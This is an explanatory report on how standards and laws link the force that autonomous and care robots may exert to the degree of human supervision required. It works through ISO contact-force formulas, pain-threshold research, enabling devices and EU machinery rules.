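# Physical force and human control in autonomous robots: how rules tie them together, and what each tier demands of operators and supervisors

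## What does it mean to tie a robot's force to human control?

Robots that work near people can injure them, and manufacturers and regulators have two broad ways to prevent this. They can limit how hard a robot may press, how fast it may move and what it may touch. They can also decide how closely a person must steer or watch it. Some rules tie the two together by allowing a robot more force, speed or bodily contact only while people control it more closely.

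For example, a robot arm on wheels in a care home might be allowed to bring a resident a cup of tea with nobody watching, but to lift the same resident out of bed only with a carer in the room who can stop it. The arm uses the same motors and software for both jobs. The staffing required depends on what the arm does to the resident's body.

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, sets nearly the same limit. Its draft Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA-1:2026) allow a robot to give physical assistance only under live supervision. A robot that delivers meals in a care home also starts out supervised, but it can earn more independence with a good record. Eide and Holt offer the scheme for comment and state that it is not an adopted standard. Their support for the rule on physical help is thin. They cite work by Saplacan and Tørresen on older people's perceptions of social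 robots, which is better evidence of what people will accept than of what robots can safely do.

Existing care robots show a similar division. *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care* classes Care Robot Yurina, which helps lift and carry patients, as cooperative, meaning that caregiver and robot share control throughout the transfer and work within arm's reach of each other. The survey rates the autonomy of three robots that drive around and work away from the user as "high".

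People who might work with robots seem to lean the same way. In the interviews behind *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026), care workers expected the least robot autonomy on average, and one said, "I give orders, he has to respond." In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), participants, some of them playing the robots, mostly chose full autonomy for tidying toys or vacuuming, but some moved to semi-autonomy as a task became more physically demanding. They did the same as cognitive demands rose, so they may have been responding to difficulty more than to danger.

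### The terms

A *force level* is a range of physical effect that a robot may have. Rule-makers can set it by contact force, pressure, speed, mass, energy or type of contact. A *control tier* is a defined degree of human control. A *coupling* is a rule that makes the force level depend on the control tier, or the tier depend on the level.

The *operator* directs the robot or starts its tasks. The *supervisor* watches one or more robots and can stop or redirect them. In the care home, a single carer may well do both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery safety, defines both terms differently. Anyone who installs, adjusts, cleans or repairs a machine counts as an operator, and a supervisor is the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. CEN, the European standards body, lists "supervisor" among the definitions the regulation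 added to those in the older machinery directive.

An *override* is a human command that takes precedence over the robot's own decision, and a stop is the plainest example. An *intervention* is broader and includes any human action that changes what the robot is doing during a task. A carer who answers the robot's question about which cup to take has intervened without overriding anything. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override its output, and to intervene or bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Cutting the power to a robot with a patient in its arms would not put it in a safe state.

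Another vocabulary places the human in, on or out of the loop, terms that Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined for robotic weapons. With a human *in the loop*, the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it can do both by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it needs no human input. Human Rights Watch added that some weapons with a person nominally on the loop belong in the last group because the supervision is so limited. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the US military directive of the time used "autonomous weapon system" for both out-of-the-loop and human-supervised weapons.

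### Two forms of coupling

A coupling can start from the force or from the control. In the first form, the force determines what control people must supply, as with the care-home lift. An older example is powered lifting machinery, for which the European Union requires a hold-to-run control, one that moves the machine only while a person holds it. Where the load and the machine cannot collide with anything, manufacturers may use automatic stops at fixed positions instead.

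In the other form, the human's control over the machine limits the force it may use. Autonomous mobile machinery must be able to operate only while its "supervisory function" is active. Through this remote function, a supervisor receives alerts and can start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position. Similarly, a self-propelled machine that a driver steers on foot must travel at a speed the driver can match by walking.

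| Form of coupling | Starting point | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force sets control | The task needs a certain force or contact | A minimum control tier | A robot may lift a patient only under live supervision |
| Control caps force | People can supply only a certain degree of control | A maximum force or speed, or no movement | A mobile machine cannot run without an active supervisory function |

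On paper the two kinds of rule can amount to the same thing, since if lifting requires a supervisor, an unsupervised robot may not lift. They differ once a task is under way. If the carer walks out halfway through a lift, a "force sets control" rule puts the care home in breach, but the arm carries on unless its makers have built in some response. Under a "control caps force" rule, the arm has to detect that the carer has gone and reduce its force, which could drop the patient. For lifting machinery in general, where a similar problem arises, the European Union requires that loads not fall freely or creep dangerously, even when the power fails or the operator stops operating the machine. A workable cap for a lifting robot would therefore have to restrict what the robot may start, while allowing it to keep holding anything it has already lifted.

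Closer human control does not always allow a robot to use more force. Technicians teach an industrial robot its movements in a manual mode that runs at reduced speed, and the new standard requires safe monitoring of that speed for heavier or stronger robots, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, puts the limit for reduced speed at 250 millimetres per second. The robot moves slowly even though a person controls it directly, because that person is often within its reach.

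### Two meanings of "force"

So far "force" has meant the contact a machine makes in the course of its work, such as when an arm bumps a nurse or a gripper pinches a finger. The word also covers force that someone uses on purpose against a person, for instance with a weapon or a police robot. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) divides the physical risks of AI-driven robots into accidental and purposeful harm. Accidents can come from badly specified goals, hardware faults, or differences between the simulations used to train a robot and the world in which it works. Purposeful harm can come from drones built to kill, but also from ordinary commercial robots whose safeguards an attacker has bypassed with a cleverly worded instruction. The same machine can therefore cause either kind of harm, depending on whether someone intends it.

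Lifting a patient belongs with machines at work, even though the contact is deliberate, because nobody directs it against the patient and the carer is there to prevent an injury.

The human has a different job in each case. When a robot works near people, the supervisor has to keep them from getting hurt, and a lower limit on contact force can do part of that automatically. When the robot is meant to use force against a person, someone has to decide whether to use it at all, and a force limit cannot replace that decision. The European Union's machinery regulation does not cover this second case, because it excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) expects autonomous weapons systems, which select and engage targets based on sensor data, to appear in law enforcement as well as war.

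### Why AI-driven robots raise the question again

With a conventional industrial robot, an engineer can assess one task in one fenced cell and decide on the force and the supervision together. A robot that runs on a general-purpose AI model is harder to assess because it can do many jobs. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, describes a shift from narrow automation towards more general systems, in a field that still has no agreed definition. The machines are already on sale. Eide and Holt cite company reports of more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries by Diligent Robotics' Moxi, and of 1X Technologies shipping its two-legged NEO to homes.

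A home robot that carries laundry and steadies someone on the stairs uses different levels of force for each job, so a single decision about supervision would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Eide and Holt's scheme therefore authorises uses instead of robots. Each grant covers one identified robot doing one class of task at one site, so the same machine can have several grants with different degrees of autonomy.

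A robot's behaviour can also change after approval. Eide and Holt describe AI-based workers as "designed to change", through remote updates or learning on the job, and warn that a robot that learns on site may differ substantively 90 days after its assessment. The European Union addresses some of this by requiring manufacturers to assess the foreseeable evolution of a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" and requiring the control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. These rules work well enough for a machine with a defined task, but it is less clear what they would mean for a robot marketed on its owner's ability to give it new ones. Perlo and colleagues go further and judge current robot regulations ill-suited to systems that combine high autonomy with continuous learning, because both strain the usual methods of safety testing.

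Test results give a reason to place the limit on a robot's force somewhere other than in the AI model's judgement. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether leading models respect the limits of a particular robot body, including force limits. Eide and Holt report that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all had violation rates of 30% or more when they had to reason about the body, the physics and the visual scene together. These models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

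### The missing scale

No single adopted scale links a robot's force in newtons to degrees of human control. Parts of one appear in machine safety standards, European machinery and AI law, drone and delivery-robot law, policy on weapons and policing, and a few draft schemes from 2025 and 2026.

The standards for industrial robots come closest to a measure of force. Under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, a Class I robot has a mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second, according to Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric. But these classes set functional safety requirements, as ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains. Those requirements concern the reliability of the robot's protective functions and do not determine who has to watch the robot.

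ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, excludes law-enforcement, military, medical, healthcare, service and consumer robots. The second part, on robot cells, also excludes law-enforcement and military uses (ISO, 2025). The care-home arm is outside the standard's scope. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014.

The AI Act has the opposite gap. The text published by the European Commission requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which links force to control in principle, but it gives no figure for force and names no tiers of control. Terms such as "human in the loop" grade control but include no measure of contact. Research has not filled the gap either. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate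 on physical safety and pay far less attention to standards, which lag behind the technology.

### Five tiers for comparing schemes

Even schemes that grade human control use the same labels differently. *ARYA* (2026), a company's design for AI systems that model the physical world, has levels A1 to A6. At its level A2, the system only proposes an action, which a human approves and carries out, whereas at A2 in Eide and Holt's scheme, the robot performs the task itself under supervision. Two products labelled "A2" could therefore need very different staffing plans.

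The table below sorts its entries into five control tiers to get round this. No standards body has adopted these tiers, and some of the placements are a matter of judgement.

| Control tier | What the person does | Loop term | Eide and Holt | *ARYA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers the robot or carries out the action | In | A0, A1 | A1, A2 |
| Live supervision | Watches throughout, ready to stop it | On | A2 | None |
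| Approval of actions | Agrees before the robot acts | In | None | A3 |
| Monitoring for exceptions | Responds to alerts and notices | On | A3, A4 | A4, A5 |
| Review afterwards | Checks records of what happened | Out | A5, with no route to reach it | A6 |

In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers built a finer, ten-point scale around the question "what should a robot do, and to what extent". Five tiers are enough to separate the jobs that people actually do. The step from approval to monitoring, for example, matches a contrast in *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* between robots that act only after the user agrees and robots that announce what they are doing and carry on unless the user objects. Asking first keeps the user in charge but requires a great deal of asking. Carrying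 on unless the user objects is less work, but it risks taking decisions away from the user.

The European Union defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so a supervisor in the EU's sense belongs in the monitoring tier, while a carer who stands beside a lift belongs in live supervision. Under the EU rule, a machine cannot run without an active supervisory function. This guarantees a working channel to a person, but that person may not be watching.

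No single label covers every aspect of a robot's autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends that hospitals report autonomy along four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who holds authority and remains accountable. The five tiers measure only the human's role, so two robots in the same tier may differ greatly in skill.

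The order of the tiers is also open to argument. They are ranked by how close the person stays to the movement as it happens, so live supervision ranks above approval. That seems right for a patient lift, because approval comes before the robot touches anyone and the danger comes after. With a weapon, the decision to fire may matter more than anything a person could do afterward, so one could reasonably rank approval higher.

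## How is a robot's force measured and sorted into levels?

The five control tiers grade what people do. Tying control to force also requires a grade for what the robot can do to a human body, and the obvious unit is the newton. The rules for industrial robots already set limits in newtons for each part of the body and include a formula for converting them into speeds. These limits suit a blunt robot arm that might bump into a healthy worker much better than they suit a humanoid in a care home.

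### The quantities

*Force* is the strength of a push, in newtons (N). *Pressure* is force divided by the area it acts on, so a needle hurts more than a thumb that pushes equally hard. *Kinetic energy*, in joules (J), is half the mass times the square of the speed, so doubling a robot's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. *Effective mass* is the mass a person would feel behind a blow. For a robot arm, it is usually less than the total mass and changes with the arm's posture and direction of movement.

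Unlike speed and effective mass, which describe the robot before it touches anyone, force and pressure exist only during contact and also depend on the person. The same arm at the same speed pushes harder on a standing person's shin than on a hand that can swing out of the way.

The length of the contact also matters. A *transient contact* is brief, and the body part is free to recoil. In a *quasi-static contact*, the robot clamps or presses a body part that cannot get away. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots compares the first to a bump and the second to a squeeze. People tolerate more force in a bump, so for most of the body the rules allow twice as much if the contact lasts less than half a second. One accident can include both, as when a robot arm knocks a person's hand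 and then pins it against a table.

### The contact formula

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Its method is *power and force limiting*, which lets a robot touch people as long as the contact stays within set limits. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the limits moved unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for robot cells. ISO (2025) labels that annex "informative", meaning it is guidance, but the main text also has clauses on limiting power and force.

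The underlying model is a collision between two masses with a spring between them. The robot, with effective mass m_R, moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H that is at rest. On contact the flesh compresses like a spring of stiffness k until the robot and the body part move at the same speed, and at that instant the force peaks. Conservation of momentum fixes the shared speed at m_R·v / (m_R + m_H). The energy that has gone into the flesh by then is ½μv², where μ, the *reduced mass*, combines the two masses:

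1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

A spring under force F stores energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit F:

v = F / √(μk)

This is a relative speed, so a person's own movement towards the robot counts as well.

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of the load. Zanella and colleagues say this estimate is often too strict. But in some postures the arm's true effective mass is higher than the estimate, and the formula's speed limit is then too high.

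The robot has to be slow enough before it touches anyone. If it moved faster and stopped only when it detected contact, it would react too late to reduce the first spike of force by much, according to earlier work cited in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024).

### A worked example

A robot arm with 26 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 15 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's constants. The force limit for both the chest and the hand is 140 N, or 280 N in a transient contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same two limits for the back of the hand.

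| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Permitted speed | Robot's kinetic energy | Energy into the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 2.2 J | 1.6 J |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 13.6 J | 0.5 J |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Cannot move | 0.13 m/s | 0.13 J | 0.13 J |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.12 J | 0.03 J |

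The robot may approach a free hand more than twice as fast as a chest, even though the force limit is the same and the hand is stiffer. The hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside, so the flesh absorbs only about half a joule and the robot keeps most of its 13.6 J of kinetic energy.

If the hand is trapped against a table, the permitted speed falls to a tenth of that for a free hand. This figure follows Zanella and colleagues, who treat a body part that cannot move as having infinite mass. The specification's method halves the force limit for a quasi-static contact but leaves the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, as if the hand could still move away. That gives 0.67 m/s, five times the trapped-hand speed based on infinite mass. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the official method may underestimate the risk of clamping, especially for the neck, arms and hands.

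The doubling for transient contact does not apply to the face. Slides from Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, list all impacts on the head and neck as not allowed. According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of ISO 10218-2 included a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. But for a robot as heavy as the one in the last two rows, the formula calls for about half that speed at the face or a trapped hand.

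A robot's safe speed therefore depends heavily on what it can detect about the person. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. If the arm could detect that it might hit only a less sensitive region, such as the torso, and that nothing could trap the person, it could move more than ten times as fast as an arm whose speed limit had to allow for clamping the person's face. Two identical arms could belong at different force levels if one had better cameras.

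### Pain or injury?

The limits mark the onset of pain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) traces them to two sources. The pressure limits come from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adult volunteers until it began to hurt. The force limits for blunt contact, which the worked example uses, are estimates from older literature, and the specification treats them as preliminary. The 140 N limit for the chest is one of these estimates, so it is less certain than its place in an international standard might suggest.

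Behrens and colleagues ran their own tests to replace the estimates. They squeezed or struck 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body, raising the load until it caused slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense up beforehand. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some regions, so a single limit protects some workers better than others. The doctors involved ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might affect vital nerves.

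Contact at the official limit would probably hurt. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han and colleagues (2022) found that pain began below the ISO values and became unbearable only above them. Very few subjects had minor bruises, even at the most pain they could bear. Like the specification, Han and colleagues used the third quartile of the measurements as the representative value. Three-quarters of the measured thresholds lie at or below that value, so contact at a limit set there would have been at least slightly painful for most of the volunteers.

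Later studies have not produced one agreed set of pain thresholds. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han and colleagues (2024) struck 37 people and measured thresholds that differed considerably from those in earlier studies, which had used different contact conditions. Still, pain usually comes well before injury, so a pain limit leaves some safety margin when a blunt object touches a healthy adult.

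### A falling humanoid

Unlike an arm bolted to a bench, a humanoid can fall on someone, and the contact formula has no term for gravity. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg and warn that a failed humanoid could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor releases about 600 J if it topples (70 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m), nearly 300 times the energy that the arm in the worked example brings to a chest. A person in the way would absorb only part of this, because the floor takes some of the impact and the robot may crumple or catch itself. But even one per cent would be about four times the formula's limit for the chest.

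If the robot then came to rest with its full weight of nearly 690 N on someone's chest, it would press with about five times the quasi-static limit. Walking more slowly would help only a little, since a humanoid standing still would fall from the same height.

In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) sorted 126 hazardous events involving humanoids into twelve types. Falls onto people were the most common at 14.3%, while dropped objects and tools made up 8.7% and harm from tools the robot was using made up 7.1%. About 29% were strikes by an arm or torso, swinging legs, or pinches during handovers, which are the events closest to what the contact formula describes. Half of the events came from online videos and the rest from research papers and demonstration reports, so the percentages are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

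### What a limit in newtons misses

At a robot safety conference in 2016, Nelson Shea asked whether a "wimpy" robot would be acceptable near people if it was handling a knife. A force limit alone would allow it. The lighter of the two ISO robot classes has a maximum force of 50 N, which is a firm poke when spread over one square centimetre but produces a hundred times the pressure on a square millimetre of blade.

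Pressure limits partly address this. DGUV (2019), the German accident insurers' association, describes a curve on which the permissible force rises from zero as the contact area increases. The curve allows almost no force over a very small area, which in effect bans sharp edges. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't help a factory that needs a robot to use a screwdriver.

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, tried to fill this gap by dropping weighted metal shapes onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks, as substitutes for human hands. Force was a poor guide to injury. With a sharp metal corner, impacts that cut the pig skin averaged 496 N (± 391 N), and those that only dented it averaged 197 N (± 192 N). The ranges overlap so much that the force reading alone was often not enough to distinguish a dent from a cut.

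Heat is a separate hazard from force, because the care-home robot that brings a cup of tea can scald the resident while barely touching them. ISO's standard for robot cells covers temperature in its own clause and excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acids. Its introduction gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which is more harmful than a large box of paper tissues.

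The limit also doesn't cover dropped loads. A 5 kg box that falls one metre lands with about 49 J of energy, however gently the robot was holding it. A strict limit on grip force could even make drops more likely, because the gripper cannot squeeze as hard.

Whether a contact causes injury depends as much on the person as on the load. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and ISO wrote its standard for workplaces where only working adults are near the robot. A contact that a factory worker would only find unpleasant might injure a resident with brittle bones or thin skin.

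A limit in newtons can also be too strict. To lift a 60 kg resident, a robot must push up with almost 600 N, more than four times the quasi-static limit for a chest. The lift can still be safe if the robot moves slowly and spreads the load over the back and thighs. A single limit low enough to prevent dangerous bumps would prohibit this lift, even though it would still allow the knife.

ISO 10218-2 excludes lifting people, and Prather and Keller say that helping an elderly person out of bed goes beyond the current collaborative standard. Zanella and colleagues add that standards have barely covered sustained contact of any kind, which can strain joints and muscles even without a collision.

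### Other ways to define a level

A rule could grade robots by energy. An engineer can estimate a robot's kinetic energy before it touches anyone, and a bump, a dropped box and a falling humanoid can all be compared in joules. But the rule would have to specify whether it limits the energy the robot carries or the energy the body absorbs. In the free-hand example, the robot carries 13.6 J and the hand absorbs half a joule of it. A cap on the robot's energy would be far too strict for that contact, while a cap on the absorbed energy requires someone to predict which body part the robot will hit.

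Energy limits also depend on the shape of the part that hits the person. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, swung metal shapes at pigs' feet in 1,080 glancing collisions. They saw no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 J for a raw edge, 1.10 J for a thin sheet and 2.68 J for a right-angled wedge. These are the energies of the moving mass, so they can be compared directly with the 13.6 J that the formula allows the arm when it approaches a free hand. With a raw edge at its tip, the same arm would reach 0.78 J at about 0.3 m/s, well below the 1.35 m/s that the formula allows.

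The true threshold for an edge may be lower still. Some cuts occurred at the gentlest settings in the study, and head-on blows did damage at less than half the energy of glancing ones. Kirschner and colleagues explain that injury depends on energy density, the energy relative to the area of contact, so their figures hold only for similar shapes. A cap on kinetic energy also does not cover slow crushing, in which the robot hardly moves but its motors keep pushing.

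A second option is to grade by mass and speed. The robot's controller can calculate both in advance and adjust the speed, whereas force is known only when it is too late. The two ISO robot classes already work partly this way. The 2024 drop tests by Kirschner and colleagues suggest that this approach can work even for sharp objects. Open wounds seemed avoidable below 0.5 m/s, and at up to 1 m/s if the effective mass was low enough.

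In one test, a robot arm pushed a screwdriver into pig claws at 0.1 m/s and the edge of a circuit board into them at 0.2 m/s. The 29 successful contacts left dents but no open wounds. The test involved only two tools and one kind of tissue, and pig skin is tougher than human skin. A grade based on mass and speed would need a separate table for each tool shape and body part. It would also put a humanoid standing still in the safest category.

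The third option is to grade by type of contact. A *contact class* describes how intimately a task involves touching people, from no contact to clinical procedures. Contact classes distinguish serving tea from lifting a resident, which no physical quantity does reliably, and a care-home manager can assign them without a force sensor. They also fit ISO's 2025 standard, which drops the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is acceptable with a sponge may be unacceptable with a blade.

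However, a contact class describes only the contact a robot is supposed to make. A robot that delivers meals belongs in the no-contact class even though it could fall on someone. The class also sets no physical limit, so a 30 kg robot and a 150 kg robot that do the same job would share a level.

The contact class is probably the best starting point for tying force to human control, because the task determines whether a carer needs to be at the bedside. Each class would then need a limit on sustained pressure, along with caps on speed and effective mass, which the robot can enforce before it touches anyone. Falls, sharp tools and hazardous loads would need separate conditions, since a robot can meet all these limits and still topple over or spill hot tea.

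Setting the force caps for each level is harder than defining the levels. The pain limits are a reasonable first approximation for blunt contact with healthy adults. The caps would have to be lower for frail people, but tests on healthy volunteers and pigs' feet cannot show how much lower.

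## Which rules for robots, machines and drones already link force to human control?

ISO 10218-1, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, comes closest to tying a level of force to a human duty. It sorts robots into two classes, which partly determine whether the person who teaches a robot its movements must hold a safety switch while it moves. European machinery law, drone law and delivery-robot law make similar links, but each uses a different physical quantity, and some do not apply yet.

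### Two classes of industrial robot

A robot that exceeds any one of the Class I limits (10 kg, 50 N and 250 mm/s) belongs in Class II, as Shida explains in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots* (2026). A 12 kg arm that moves at 100 mm/s is therefore in the same class as a one-tonne welding robot. Taczała writes that the classes are based on the robot's design parameters, and ISO (2025) prescribes a test for measuring a Class I robot's maximum force.

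Class I robots can hardly hurt anyone through blunt contact. An unloaded 10 kg robot moving at 250 mm/s has about 0.3 J of kinetic energy, and a force of 50 N is below even the 65 N contact limit for the face. Few industrial robots are this weak, and in *The new standards for industrial robots*, IBF Solutions expects the vast majority to fall into Class II.

The safety functions of a Class I robot usually need only performance level b, a reliability grade that allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A robot cell's protective stop, which halts the robot when someone trips a sensor or opens a gate, needs level d by default, or less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Designers can depart from the default only after a more thorough risk assessment.

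The class also affects the person using the robot. Technicians usually program a robot with a teach pendant, a hand-held controller on a cable. The pendant of a Class II robot must have an enabling device, but a Class I robot can do without one if a risk assessment shows that the risk is low enough. Shida, who works for IDEC, a maker of enabling devices, advises that fitting one is probably still the best way to comply when people use a pendant to move a Class I robot.

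### How the enabling device works

An ordinary hold-to-run button protects a person who lets go, but not one who panics or gets an electric shock and clenches their hand. The enabling device has three positions to cover both reactions, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle one. Guidance and older manufacturers' manuals describe a procedure along these lines:

1. The worker turns the robot's mode selector to manual. ANSI describes a selector that locks in each position, for example with a key. On the robots covered by *Safe Working Procedures*, manual mode activates the enabling device and blocks commands from a computer link or remote panel.
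2. The worker carries the pendant through the safety gate. *Safety, Operation Panel, Teach Pendant* gives the reason, which is that nobody else can then take over the robot without the worker's knowledge.
3. The worker squeezes the switch to its middle position. This permits movement but does not start it, as ABB explains in the manual for one of its older robots. The worker has to give a separate command to move the arm.
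4. If the worker lets go or squeezes too hard, the robot stops.
5. The worker releases the switch as soon as the robot no longer needs to move.

The switch only helps if the person holding it is paying attention. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for US workplace inspectors based on the 2012 version of the national standard, says the person teaching the robot should control both the robot and the equipment connected to it. That person should also know the task being programmed and how the parts of the system affect one another. In a large system, they can easily activate the wrong function while standing within the robot's reach.

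The speed limit of 250 mm/s gives the person time to react. If a worker takes half a second to let go, a robot at that speed travels 12.5 cm before it begins to brake. At 2 m/s, it would travel a metre. Some robots also have a full-speed manual mode, which demands more of the person in control. *Safe Working Procedures* reserves this mode for trained staff who know the risks.

OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, adjustment and repair, when people are often inside the fence. In one case, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. OSHA lists the lack of an enabling device among the possible causes, along with poor visibility and not knowing what the program would do. It also warns that people become so familiar with a robot that they put themselves in dangerous positions. An enabling device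 does little to prevent this, because a worker can hold it correctly while standing in the wrong place.

This duty applies only when someone controls the robot manually. In automatic mode, the same Class II robot can run at full speed with nobody watching it, because a fence keeps people safe. The standard requires close human control only when someone has to go inside the fence.

### Sharing a workspace

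Some jobs need a person and a robot in the same space while the robot runs automatically. Shida lists three methods for Class II robots, only one of which relies on human control. A workplace can use the methods alone or together.

*Speed and separation monitoring* uses a laser scanner or similar sensor to detect someone approaching, and slows or stops the robot before they can reach it. In the simplest version that OSHA describes, the robot stops when anyone enters the area and resumes after everyone has left.

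The scanner has to react early enough to allow for both the person's and the robot's movement. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, its controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to stop. Machine-safety standards commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. In those 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 m and the arm covers 0.3 m, so the robot must begin to respond when they are at least 1.1 m apart. Designers add a margin for measurement error and for an outstretched arm. A faster or heavier robot usually needs a larger zone because it takes more distance to stop.

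*Power and force limiting* is the method behind the contact formula. The robot may be too weak or slow to exceed the limits, or joint sensors may make it slow down or stop when it touches something. OSHA recommends measuring the force of each expected contact before acceptance testing. Many workplaces combine this method with distance monitoring, so the robot works quickly when it is alone and slows down when someone comes near.

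With *hand guiding*, a worker steers the robot directly while pressing a hold-to-run control. In OSHA's example, the worker guides the robot to grasp a heavy box and place it on a truck. The robot does all the lifting but moves only when the worker directs it.

The first two methods don't require anyone to supervise the robot, because a sensor or a force limit protects the worker beside it. Hand guiding comes closest to allowing more force in return for closer human control, because a person directs each movement of a load that might be hard to keep within the contact limits if the robot moved it alone. However, this control mainly protects the person guiding the robot. A colleague standing behind the load can't stop the robot by releasing a switch, and depends on the worker noticing them.

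These methods matter for the care-home lift even though the industrial standard does not cover it. A robot cannot stay away from a resident while lifting them, and the lift requires more force than the contact limits allow. Of the three methods, that leaves something like hand guiding, in which a carer directs the movement.

ISO standards are voluntary, but much of their practical effect comes from regulators and employers. In the United States, the trade association A3 has published both parts as a national standard and added a third on the use of robot cells, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026). The third part covers user duties that the ISO standards leave out.

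### Robots that fall when they stop

The enabling device protects the worker only if stopping the robot is safe. When the worker releases the switch, a robot arm bolted to the floor stays where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting its power may make it fall on the worker.

ISO 25785-1, a draft standard, is meant to cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, including those with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on the text. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication around the middle of 2028, after a wider round of comments and voting.

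The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid in someone's home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The standard would therefore cover a humanoid that walks by itself but not the same machine driven entirely by remote control, though either could fall on a person just as heavily. A separate second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

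Two other ISO drafts cover related machines. ISO 26058-1, a working draft, covers industrial mobile robots that do not need active balancing. The revision of ISO 13482, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use, had reached a final draft in the approval phase by June 2026 and will replace the 2014 edition. It includes conditions for physical contact between people and robots, which makes it the most relevant of these standards to care work.

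In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, 周 and 张 (2026) write that China plans a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard would tie human control to the type of contact by requiring the user to actively confirm any intimate physical interaction. This is approval of actions in the five control tiers, but the person who approves is the one the robot will touch, not a supervisor.

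It is unclear whether "intimate" would include lifting someone out of bed. The requirement appears alongside limits on emotional companionship, which suggests that the ministry is thinking more of affection than of force. The standard is still at the planning stage. From 3 to 9 December 2026, the ministry is taking comments on the plan to write it and on plans for eight other humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety.

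### Supervision under European machinery law

The European Union's rule on supervising autonomous mobile machinery does not apply yet either. It is part of the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. Some older guidance gives the date as 14 January, which the Union later corrected, as IBF Solutions notes.

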